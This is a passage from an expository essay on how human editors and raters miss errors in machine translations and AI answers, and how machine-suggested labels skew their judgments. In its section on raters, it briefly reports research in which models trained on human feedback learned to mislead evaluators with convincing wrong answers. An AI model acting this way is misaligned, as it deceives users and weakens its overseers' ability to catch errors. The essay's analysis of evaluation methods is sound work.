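| All problems | 27.3 | 22.3 |

The students who worked on the literal draft made more edits, and many of those edits failed. The texts based on the idiomatic draft had fewer problems in total. They might still be worse to read or more misleading, because the annotators sometimes considered the errors in that draft more serious. Their problems would have to be about 22% more serious on average to offset the difference in number.

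Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that students may have missed a higher share of errors because they trusted the fluent French too much, found it harder to compare sentences whose structure differed from the English, or became less alert when there was less to fix. Chance could also explain the result, since the study used only six students per draft and one editorial. Across both annotators' counts, individual students left between 8 and 25 errors in the literal draft, so a difference of two errors between the averages means little. The difference in percentages is larger, but it needs to be tested again with more texts and with professionals.

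Some of the rise in the percentage of errors missed could also come from a change in the mix of errors. Suppose a draft has ten obvious errors, of which editors miss 20%, and ten subtle ones, of which they miss 80%. They leave 2 + 8 = 10 of the 20, or 50%. If a better system makes eight fewer obvious errors, equally careful editors leave 0.4 + 8 = 8.4 of the 12, or 70%. The percentage rises even though the final text contains fewer errors.

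### When a better draft gives a worse final text

The number of errors left is the number in the draft multiplied by the share that editors miss. A draft with fewer errors therefore leaves more of them in the final text only if

share missed in the better draft / share missed in the worse draft > errors in the worse draft / errors in the better draft

In the GPT-5 experiment, editors left 70.8% of the errors in the idiomatic draft untouched, compared with 49.2% in the other draft. The idiomatic draft started with fewer errors (24, compared with 31) but ended with more untouched ones, because the ratio of the untouched rates (1.44) was higher than the ratio of the error counts (1.29). The numbers would have been equal if editors had missed 63.6% of the errors in the idiomatic draft. If failed and partial corrections also count as missed, the ratio of the rates drops to about 1.13, and the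 idiomatic draft has fewer missed errors than the other.

Yamada's results show how much the number of errors in the draft matters. In 2014, 43 similar students had corrected a draft of the Steve Jobs passage from Google's statistical system. It contained 31 major errors, and the students failed to correct 22% of them. The neural draft of 2017 contained only 10, and students failed to correct 32%. The share left uncorrected rose by a factor of about 1.4, almost the same as in the GPT-5 experiment, but the number of major errors in the draft fell by a factor of 3.1. As a result, the finished texts had an average of 3.2 major errors instead of 6.9. The students came from different years and partly from different universities, but only an implausibly large difference between the two groups would reverse this result.

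Better drafts have probably led to better final texts in most cases, because systems have become so much more accurate. Minder and colleagues also found that worse drafts led to worse final texts in their mixed group. The risk of a worse final text is greatest when a change makes drafts more fluent without making them much more accurate, as a prompt for natural style can. The risk also increases if the remaining errors are more serious, since an error count gives the same weight to a misplaced comma and a missing "not".

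### Reading the source first

Awkward grammar is visible in the draft, but an editor usually has to consult the source to find a wrong meaning. In *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested whether showing students the source first would help. Twenty master's students in Geneva corrected DeepL drafts of an English news article, 12 working in French and 8 in Italian. For half of the article, each student saw the English sentence first and had to click to see the draft, and for the other half the order was reversed.

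When the draft came first, students spent an average of 57.8 seconds on a sentence before opening the English source. Screen recordings showed that most began researching or editing during that time, and some finished the sentence before looking at the source. When the source came first, they spent 4.2 seconds on it, about as long as it takes to read a sentence once.

Students corrected 50.5% of the marked errors when they saw the source first and 50.0% when they saw the draft first, though the statistical uncertainty doesn't rule out a benefit of up to about 7 percentage points from seeing the source first. Students made more optional changes to wording that was already correct when they saw the source first, about 5 per 100 words compared with 4. Reading the source first may have made the draft less of an influence on their style without helping them find its errors.

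A likely reason is that students read the source sentence once but don't check each part of the draft against it. By the time they reach "warm water", they may have forgotten the word *heißem* ("hot"). Volkart and colleagues mention an experiment by Ciobanu and colleagues (2019) that fits this explanation. Revisers who heard the source through speech synthesis while they worked produced better revisions, especially where the meaning was wrong.

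Telling editors to change more could lead them to introduce new errors. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) examined how 20 Spanish undergraduates corrected ChatGPT drafts of a short German article on inflation in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*. Of 132 problems and unnecessary changes, 51% involved errors by ChatGPT, and 21% were errors that students had introduced into correct passages. All 132 came from 12 of the students. The researchers recorded no errors in the other eight students' versions, so even inexperienced editors can correct a fluent draft well, at least when it is only about 127 words long.

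### Do professionals miss fewer errors?

Students' high missed-error rates may partly reflect their inexperience, but professionals miss errors too. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, found that eight professional translators doing ordinary post-editing fixed only 62.5% of the critical errors planted in their drafts.

Editors also tend to miss errors of meaning in commercial work. Comparin and Mendes's *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing* (2017) examines errors in Italian customer-service emails and travel descriptions at Unbabel, a company that combines machine translation with an online community of human editors. The first human edit reduced fluency errors from 848 to 83, a drop of 90%, and accuracy errors from 236 to 55, a drop of 77%. An accuracy error was therefore more than twice as likely as a fluency error to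 remain.

The true gap may be smaller. The marking tool allowed only one label on each stretch of text, and the annotator gave priority to grammar. If a stretch contained both a grammatical error and a wrong meaning, the wrong meaning may have been counted only after an editor fixed the grammar.

It helps to have a second professional check the text, but they may find problems that the first only partly fixed. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, studied German translations at the European Commission. If a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style in a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error there again. The researchers suggest that the machine draft had primed the experts. Some sentences may also be hard for anyone to translate.

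### Raters and confident answers

A translator can compare "warm" with *heißem* in a moment, but a feedback worker may need far longer to verify a claim about medicine or tax law than to read it. A confident tone may then lead the worker to miss errors, as natural French led the translation students to.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on the models of the time by adding hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model began its cautious answer with "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and its assertive answer with a recipe. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers marked 300 examples of each kind as a standard.

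The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The standard they were measured against isn't perfectly neutral, since the researchers who set it also had a hypothesis to test. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the missed errors. In a related test, the same type of raters correctly gave lower scores to answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence each specific judgment.

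Another group scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error far less. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). That alone doesn't prove bias, since good answers may deserve to sound confident.

Training on such judgments can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after training on human feedback, models' wrong answers became more convincing and evaluators misjudged them more often.

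Newer research confirms that finding errors is hard for raters, though it offers less evidence about tone. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 error marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged only 45.3% correct. Across the tasks they examined, the errors that language models correctly marked overlapped little with the passages people had marked, which suggests that people also missed many real errors.

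Editors leave some of these errors because they lack expertise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts in judging how well messages expressed empathy. Their median agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowd workers' ratings were too generous. The crowd workers had no training in the experts' frameworks, so careful reading alone might not have helped them.

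Even carefully chosen raters may need a second check. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, used 44 annotators to judge answers about countries where they had spent at least half their lives. Two language models also searched the same answers for errors the annotators might have missed, and people then confirmed or rejected what the models found. None of these projects measured how often the specialists developers now hire for difficult tasks miss errors in confident answers. Given the results for professional translators, expertise probably doesn't remove the problem, but specialists should recognize more errors when they look.

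### How a fluency bonus enters the reward model

A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, as described earlier. Suppose that answer A is wrong but confident and deserves a score of 1.0, while answer B is right but hesitant and deserves 1.5. A rater who judges them on merit prefers A with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. Now suppose that raters give every confident answer a bonus *b* without realizing it:

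P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(1.0 + b - 1.5)))

If the bonus *b* is 1, the probability that raters choose A rises to 62%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so it places A half a point above B instead of half a point below. If both answers are confident, the bonus cancels, as shared clichés did. The reward model therefore learns the bonus from pairs that differ in tone.

Collecting more labels reduces only the random variation. With 100 labels for this pair, the share preferring A will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 62%. With 10,000, it will be within about half a point. The developer gets a more precise estimate of what raters choose, but their choices still include the bonus. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all share the same tendency.

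Random slips are less harmful than a shared bonus, which can reverse the ranking. If unbiased raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, the share preferring A rises from 38% to 0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 62%, or about 40%. The reward model then underestimates the gap between the answers but still ranks B first.

A developer who then trains another model towards high scores rewards it for sounding confident as well as for being right. Hosking and colleagues found a possible example in Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. At the same rated quality, it was more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores in a different way. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other respects.

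They suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or combining several people's judgments more carefully than by a simple average. Training could reduce the bonus raters give to confident answers. Developers could also measure this bonus by showing raters pairs of answers with the same content, one confident and one cautious. If raters choose the confident version 73% of the time, the bonus is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and the developer can subtract it from the scores of confident answers. This works only if the bonus is roughly constant. If raters rely more on tone when they know little about a topic, a single correction will be too small for difficult questions and too large for easy ones.

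## Ratings made with a machine's suggestion on screen

One way to reduce missed errors is to have software look for them first. If a checking program highlights "warm" in the filter instruction, the post-editor is more likely to compare it with *heißem*. The highlight is a suggested label, which is a rating, category or error mark that a machine proposes to the person who must decide. Unlike a draft, which gives that person wording to judge, a suggested label gives them a proposed judgment.

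Researchers can see how much an editor changed by comparing the edited text with the draft, but when a rating matches the machine's suggestion, they can't tell from the rating whether the rater reached it independently or just repeated the suggestion. Leaving text unmarked can also influence people. If the program highlights "warm" but nothing in the first half of the sentence, the post-editor may assume that the first half is fine and not notice that "only" is missing.

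### Error marks for post-editors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested error highlights with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Another 6 had edited the same drafts beforehand, and the remaining 12 assessed the results.

Each of the 24 translators worked under one of four conditions, with three per condition in each language. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights on words that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed. The other two groups saw highlights generated by software, one using a model trained on human error marks and the other using a measure of how uncertain the translation system had been about its wording.

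Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, such as a wrong number or a missing negation. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%.

The highlights didn't achieve this just by pointing at the errors. Translators corrected 60% of the planted errors with either kind of highlight, although the uncertainty measure had marked all of them and the trained model only 62%. Nobody in the group without highlights corrected either of two wrong acronyms in one medical sentence. Translators whose highlights came from earlier editors corrected 58% of them, although those highlights marked only one of the two acronyms, and only in Dutch. Highlights may make people more alert in general, or that group may have had more careful translators. But when the trained model left some invented content unmarked, only three of the six translators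 using its highlights removed it, compared with all six who worked without highlights.

The Italian group changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch group changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them, but the highlights affected where they edited. Dutch translators who saw no highlights were already 2.6 times as likely to edit the passages that earlier editors had changed as to edit other passages. Those who saw these passages highlighted were 4.3 times as likely.

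Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the two languages. With three translators per condition, personal habits could also explain much of it. The benefits of highlighting also differed by language. In a sample of the finished Italian texts, reviewers found an average of 44 remaining errors per translator with highlights from earlier editors and 98 with no highlights. In Dutch, the averages were 120 with those highlights and 101 without.

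Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Van Tellingen and colleagues found a similar gap between what translators did and what they noticed in a smaller experiment. They highlighted by hand any planted error the software had missed, so that every planted error was marked. Their eight translators corrected about 91% of the planted errors with highlights, compared with 62.5% in ordinary post-editing. Yet five of the eight thought the highlights had made no difference to the errors they found. When each highlight came with a proposed correction, seven said it helped them detect errors, but the translators corrected slightly fewer of the planted errors (84%).

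The 91% correction rate comes from highlights that covered every serious error. One of the programs had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors by itself. If translators corrected 91% of those 11 and 62.5% of the five unmarked ones, they would correct (11 × 0.91 + 5 × 0.625)/16, or about 82%, of the total. That is still clearly better than 62.5%, provided that the highlights don't make people less careful with unmarked text.

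### Error marks for translation raters

Raters who evaluate translation systems also mark errors, but they then score the translation, and developers use the scores to decide which system is best. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) compared professional translators' ratings of German translations with and without AI assistance. In the usual procedure, the rater marks each error as minor or major and then gives a score from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 marked the errors first. The rater corrected these marks and then chose a score without a suggestion.

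Assisted raters marked an average of 1.63 errors per passage, compared with 0.45 for unassisted raters and 1.51 proposed by GPT-4. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, so GPT-4's error marks lowered scores even though they included no suggested score. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

The extra marks could mean that unassisted raters missed many errors or that assisted raters accepted too many false ones. To check whether people were still reading carefully, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. For example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in "squirrels are never". Assisted raters marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted raters. But assisted raters scored the damaged version of a passage lower than the intact one in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted raters.

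The assisted raters were evidently not accepting suggestions automatically. Their acceptance rate also fell from 84% just before these obvious failures to 73% right after. But a squirrel in a sentence about a meeting is much easier to notice than "warm" in place of "hot", so the test doesn't rule out automation bias for subtle errors.

GPT-4 found no errors in about 24% of the passages, and the raters added none in 88% of these. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that GPT-4 finds most errors, and they propose saving money by not showing such passages to people. However, raters who trusted the absence of marks would have produced the same result. An independent group could rate those passages without suggestions to distinguish the two explanations.

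The correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with assistance, probably because both raters started from the same marks. Assisted scores also matched an earlier expert evaluation of the same translations better than unassisted scores did, which suggests that some of the added agreement reflected the translations' actual quality. But the assisted raters and GPT-4 both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model that produced the suggestions, and propose using two different language models to produce the marks.

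### Suggested categories for a subjective task

Translation raters can check an error mark against the source, but in other tasks several answers may be reasonable. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruiting 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from people in New York discussing vaccines and COVID-19, and annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" for a reason to be vaccinated. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

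Some annotators worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text below the excerpt or already highlighted among the options. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators couldn't see them and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they could. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface highlighted them.

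Annotators who saw the suggestions didn't work faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but their results on simple comprehension checks didn't change significantly, so the added confidence is weak evidence of better labels.

These labels can also serve as the answer key for testing a model. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 against the majority labels with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model and the key match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. For one label, it is:

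F1 = 2 × excerpts where both apply the label / (excerpts the model labels + excerpts the key labels)

Suppose GPT-4 applies a label to 20 excerpts and unassisted annotators apply it to 10, with 8 in common. The score is 2 × 8/(20 + 10), or 0.53. If annotators who see GPT-4's suggestions apply the label to 19 excerpts, with 17 in common, the score becomes 2 × 17/(20 + 19), or 0.87. GPT-4's answers are the same in both cases, and its score rises only because the annotators' labels, which serve as the answer key, have changed.

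In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose in this way from 0.47 to 0.79, and a Llama model's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw Llama's suggestions instead. A developer using the assisted key would think either model was far better at the task than the unassisted key indicated.

The unassisted labels may be wrong. Annotators with 20 labels to consider can overlook some that they would accept if reminded, and they agreed only moderately when working alone. But the suggestions changed how common some motives appeared to be. Without suggestions, majorities of annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions on screen, they found it in 19, and it tied for second place. Someone planning a vaccination campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels, and the experiment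 can't show which set describes the speakers better.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Taking a majority vote works well when raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose five raters judge whether an answer is correct, and each errs 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them err, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five raters err. Majority voting reduces the error rate from 20% to 5.8%.

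Now suppose that all five raters see the same wrong suggestion. If each follows it 60% of the time and otherwise errs 20% of the time, as before, a rater's chance of being wrong is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Replacing 0.2 and 0.8 in the formula with 0.68 and 0.32 gives a chance of about 81% that the majority is wrong. Voting now makes errors more likely, because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

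Suppose the machine, like a single rater, is right 80% of the time. When its suggestion is right, each rater errs only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the time, and the majority is almost never wrong. The table gives the averages over right and wrong suggestions.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions that are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single rater is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| All five raters agree | 33% | 56% |
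| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 17% |

Individual raters are exactly as accurate as before and agree much more often, but the majority label is wrong nearly three times as often. A developer who checked only agreement would conclude that the labels had improved. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues warn against treating agreement as a sign of reliability when all the raters have seen the same suggestions.

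In this example, the suggestions would have to be right about 93% of the time for the assisted vote to be as accurate as the unassisted one. The real threshold may be lower because raters tend to find the same items difficult, so even an unassisted vote is rarely as accurate as the calculation implies. People may also follow right suggestions more often than wrong ones.

### Raters who accept a choice they didn't make

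*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters notice when a label isn't theirs. It adapted a method psychologists had used to study "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another. The test matters because asking raters to confirm or explain a label might seem a good way to find out whether they agree with it.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as the worker's choice. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 workers never objected.

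A worker compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link to Venus. The next page displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% overstates how many workers changed their minds. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on the content of the swapped answer. Another 69 fitted the original choice, and 71 were too vague to match to either answer. Some workers may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

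The swaps were easy to miss because the page didn't show the two answers side by side or mark them as A and B. Many pairs may also have been close, since the workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. An ordinary rating platform records the original click, so the experiment doesn't show that stored preference labels are wrong. It matters more for projects that ask people to approve labels already on the screen. In those projects, raters who don't object to a label, or who give a plausible reason for it, might not have chosen it themselves.

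Wu also swapped labels before training reward models, to see whether a developer would notice. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% of the labels did little damage when the swapped pairs were clear-cut, but it nearly destroyed what the model learned when they were the closest pairs, which are probably also the ones where raters rely on suggestions most. If raters had labeled the test pairs with the same suggestions as the training pairs, the damage could have been completely invisible in the test results.

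### Showing evidence or a verdict

An assistant can also help raters without proposing a judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for people checking facts in AI answers. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which trained fact-checkers had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The assistant, also a Gemini model, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

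The evidence for a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C might be two quotations: adults need 40 mg a day, and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only the quotations has to decide whether the sentence is accurate, while one who sees the full output also reads that it is.

The AI's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, while individual crowd workers working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers. Jain and colleagues therefore concentrated on these sentences and gave separate groups of workers different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual workers in three of the groups.

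| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row as (69.8 − 0.605 × 86)/0.395. Workers who saw verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them it could make mistakes. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, although its lead over the version with verdicts could be due to chance.

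Under the assumptions of the voting example, these figures imply that workers followed right verdicts about half the time and wrong ones about a quarter of the time. They could sometimes recognize bad advice, but not often enough to cancel its effect.

Two other attempts to reduce this reliance had little success. Jain and colleagues showed one group an AI argument for each verdict. This avoided the harm from wrong verdicts but didn't help when the AI was right, perhaps because people skipped the long text. Other groups could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw wrong verdicts still did worse than those who worked alone.

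### When suggestions help

Whether a verdict helps depends on how often it is right. If *a* is the share of right verdicts, the accuracy figures above imply that showing verdicts is better than showing only evidence when:

86a + 45(1 − a) > 79.3a + 64(1 − a)

This holds if *a* is above about 0.74. Verdicts are better than no help if *a* is above about 0.53. These thresholds come from difficult sentences and one group of workers, so they are only rough guides.

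If an AI is right nearly all the time, a developer might show its verdict on every item, but most items may not need a human rater. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people where it wasn't. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than the AI alone. When the people also had evidence from the assistant, it reached 91.3%. Some of the last gain may be due to practice, because the researchers let workers from earlier rounds take part. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

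This division of work makes the AI's suggested verdicts less useful to the remaining raters. They receive the items on which the AI is least reliable, so the suggestions they see are the most likely to be wrong and need overruling.

In a later round, more practised workers were 74.1% accurate on the difficult sentences without help. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence levels, reduced this to 70.0%, and showing only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Expert feedback workers may therefore gain less from an assistant than beginners do, and could lose accuracy if it shows its conclusions.

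Professional translators are also skilled, but error marks helped them find planted errors, probably because they can easily check a marked word against the source. A verdict on a factual claim gives a rater nothing to check unless it comes with evidence. Suggestions therefore seem most useful when they show a skilled person where to look for a problem that can be quickly confirmed.

Developers can measure how suggestions affect their own raters by withholding them from a random share of items and comparing the labels. They can also plant errors that the software leaves unmarked, as Zouhar and colleagues did, though the errors should be subtler than the ones in that study. Labels used to test a model should come from people who haven't seen that model's suggestions. This costs more, but otherwise the suggestions influence the labels the model is tested against.

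## Effort, speed and fatigue

Clients pay for machine drafts, and developers pay for suggested labels, partly because they expect people to work faster with them. But a faster task can still be hard, and an editor or rater who tires during a long day may miss more errors by the end.

### Three kinds of effort

A German maintenance manual might contain the line "Die Pumpe erst von der Leitung trennen, wenn sie leer ist", which the machine translates as "Disconnect the pump from the line only when the pump is empty." The word *sie* could refer to the pump or the line, because both nouns are feminine. The post-editor spends three minutes with the manual's diagrams, works out that the line has to be empty, and changes the second "pump" to "line". One edit in 12 words gives an edit rate of 0.08. The next sentence, also 12 words long, needs four terms from the client's word list. The post-editor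 types them in 20 seconds, and the edit rate is 0.33.

*Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016), a survey of the research, describes three kinds of effort that the translation scholar Hans Krings distinguished. Temporal effort is the time a text takes. Technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving words, which researchers measure by logging keystrokes or estimate from the edit rate. Cognitive effort, or mental load, is the thinking needed to find errors and plan corrections. The pump sentence takes nine times as long as its neighbour and far more thought, but needs only a quarter as many edits.

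Editing time also depends on the type of edit. Koponen reports that sentences that are quick to edit tend to need changes to word endings or simple substitutions, while slow ones more often need their words reordered or a mistranslated idiom corrected. Editors differ more in their time and keystrokes than in how much of the text they change.

*Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* (Moorkens, 2018) describes an experiment with 80 machine-translated passages. Among four experienced editors, the correlation between the time a passage took and the amount of editing was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among ten students it was 0.11, so the amount of editing barely predicted their time. People also can't easily predict effort by looking at a draft. Six raters sorted the passages beforehand by how much work each would need, and all six agreed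 on only 13 of the 80.

### How much time a draft saves

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues tested whether better drafts save more time. Fifteen professional post-editors each produced a Czech version of the same 99 passages of English news, legal, audit and technical text. Thirteen neural systems supplied drafts, but for some documents the editors had no draft or were given a finished human translation without knowing it. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the results.

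The table shows some of the drafts. BLEU is an automatic score for how closely a system's output matches reference translations. A similarity of 1 would mean the editor changed nothing.

| Draft | BLEU | Similarity of draft and edited text | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Fastest system to edit | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| System with the lowest BLEU | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.1 |
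| No draft | – | – | 6.0 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

Drafts from better systems needed fewer changes, but they didn't reliably save time. Editors changed much less of the whole-document system's drafts than of the weakest system's, yet spent 56% longer per word on them. For six of the 13 systems, correcting a draft took at least as long as translating without one, though for one of those six it was only 0.02 seconds per word slower.

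Each system's eight documents went to eight different editors, so a few slow editors could raise its average editing time. The software also recorded interruptions as thinking time. Zouhar and colleagues therefore capped thinking time before the first edit at 10 seconds per word, and they acknowledge that the cap significantly affected the results. The experiment is better evidence that small differences in draft quality don't predict editing time than that good drafts slow people down.

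Large differences in draft quality do seem to matter. For *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, translated 112 short English documents. For each document and language, one translator worked unaided, one corrected a Google Translate draft and one corrected a draft from mBART-50, an open model with much lower automatic quality scores. The table shows the median gain in words per minute over unaided translation.

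| Target language | With Google drafts | With mBART-50 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +119% | +61% |
| Italian | +96% | +95% |
| Arabic | +84% | +10% |
| Ukrainian | +71% | +14% |
| Turkish | +34% | +12% |
| Vietnamese | +32% | +23% |

The differences between languages partly reflect differences between individual translators, since there were only three for each language. The researchers didn't check the quality of the finished texts, so some of the speed could have come from missing errors. Four of the 18 translators rated post-editing as slower than unaided translation, although all of them had worked faster with drafts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a few especially bad sentences may shape a translator's impression more than the average sentence does.

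Commercial data show a similar range. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed 90 million words that 879 professionals translated, post-edited or revised for TranslateMedia over two and a half years. On average, they got through 66% more words per hour when post-editing than when translating, which would reduce the time for a given text by about 40% (1 − 1/1.66 ≈ 0.40). Results ranged from a 130% gain in speed (English to French) to a 7% loss (English to Swedish).

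Average speeds can also misrepresent the typical job. Post-editing from English into Polish was on average 18% faster than unaided translation, but only because a small number of jobs were extremely fast. Without the extreme values, post-editing was 4% slower across the remaining 89% of post-editing jobs.

Across all languages, editors who changed more of the machine's wording tended to work more slowly, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.37). It weakened to −0.19 when Terribile included edits to translation memory matches.

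TranslateMedia's managers chose which texts to send for post-editing, so those texts may have been easier. The software also deleted any pause of more than two minutes, which removed coffee breaks but would also have removed the three minutes the post-editor spent looking at the pump diagrams. The figures therefore understate the time post-editing saves if it requires less research than unaided translation, and overstate it if it requires more.

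### Mental load

Krings found in 2001 that post-editing generally required more mental effort than unaided translation, whatever the quality of the draft. His participants had to say their thoughts aloud, which slowed them down. Later researchers mostly tracked eye movements, assuming that people look longer or more often at words that take more thought.

Two experiments from 2015 had results favourable to machine drafts. In one, which Moorkens describes, Arlene Koglin found that 14 students translated news texts about the American Tea Party movement into Portuguese with less mental effort when they had a draft. In the other, Michael Carl, Silke Gutermuth and Silvia Hansen-Schirra had 24 translators work on six texts from English into German. All of them saved time, keystrokes and mental effort by correcting machine drafts, though they said afterwards that they preferred to translate from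 scratch.

Researchers also study pauses in typing. Isabel Lacruz and Gregory Shreve argue that clusters of short pauses indicate heavy mental effort, and they found such effort where editors repaired bad syntax and mistranslated idioms. But researchers can't tell from a pause what the editor was thinking about. Koponen notes that Sharon O'Brien, an early researcher on pauses, had difficulty linking their position and length to particular mental processes.

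A lower mental load isn't necessarily good for the finished text. Post-editors look mostly at the translation (79% of eye fixations in Moorkens's student group) and look at the source much less than people who translate unaided. They may therefore be saving some of that effort by checking less.

The number of fixations also correlated closely with time (0.94) among Moorkens's experienced editors, so a draft that saves time will usually reduce fixations too. For a translator's working day, the load per hour matters more than the load per text. Suppose a draft reduces the mental effort for a text by 30% and the time by 40%. The effort per hour is then 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 times what it was. A translator who fills the saved time with more post-editing does 17% more mental work in a day, even though each text takes less effort.

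### Fatigue, boredom and rare errors

An editor who misses "warm" in the filter instruction at five in the afternoon may be tired, bored or no longer watching closely. Fatigue is a loss of capacity or willingness that builds up with effort and lessens with rest. Boredom comes from work that doesn't hold a person's interest, and can begin within minutes, long before fatigue.

Attention can also decline when people watch for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, though the work was physically light. As errors in drafts become rarer, post-editing may become more like this task.

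Different causes can produce the same editing pattern. A falling rolling edit rate, for example, could mean that the editor is tired, bored or inattentive, or just that the draft has reached an easier passage. A short rest should help a tired editor, while a bored one may recover by switching to a different text. If editors miss errors because errors are rare, they should miss a smaller share of them when errors are more frequent, even with the same hours and breaks.

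Most experiments on post-editing speed were not designed to measure fatigue. Sarti and colleagues did test whether document order helped explain how long translators took, and found no significant effect. But practice could have offset tiredness, and tired editors can keep up their speed while catching fewer errors. The evidence that post-editing is unusually tiring therefore comes mainly from translators' own reports.

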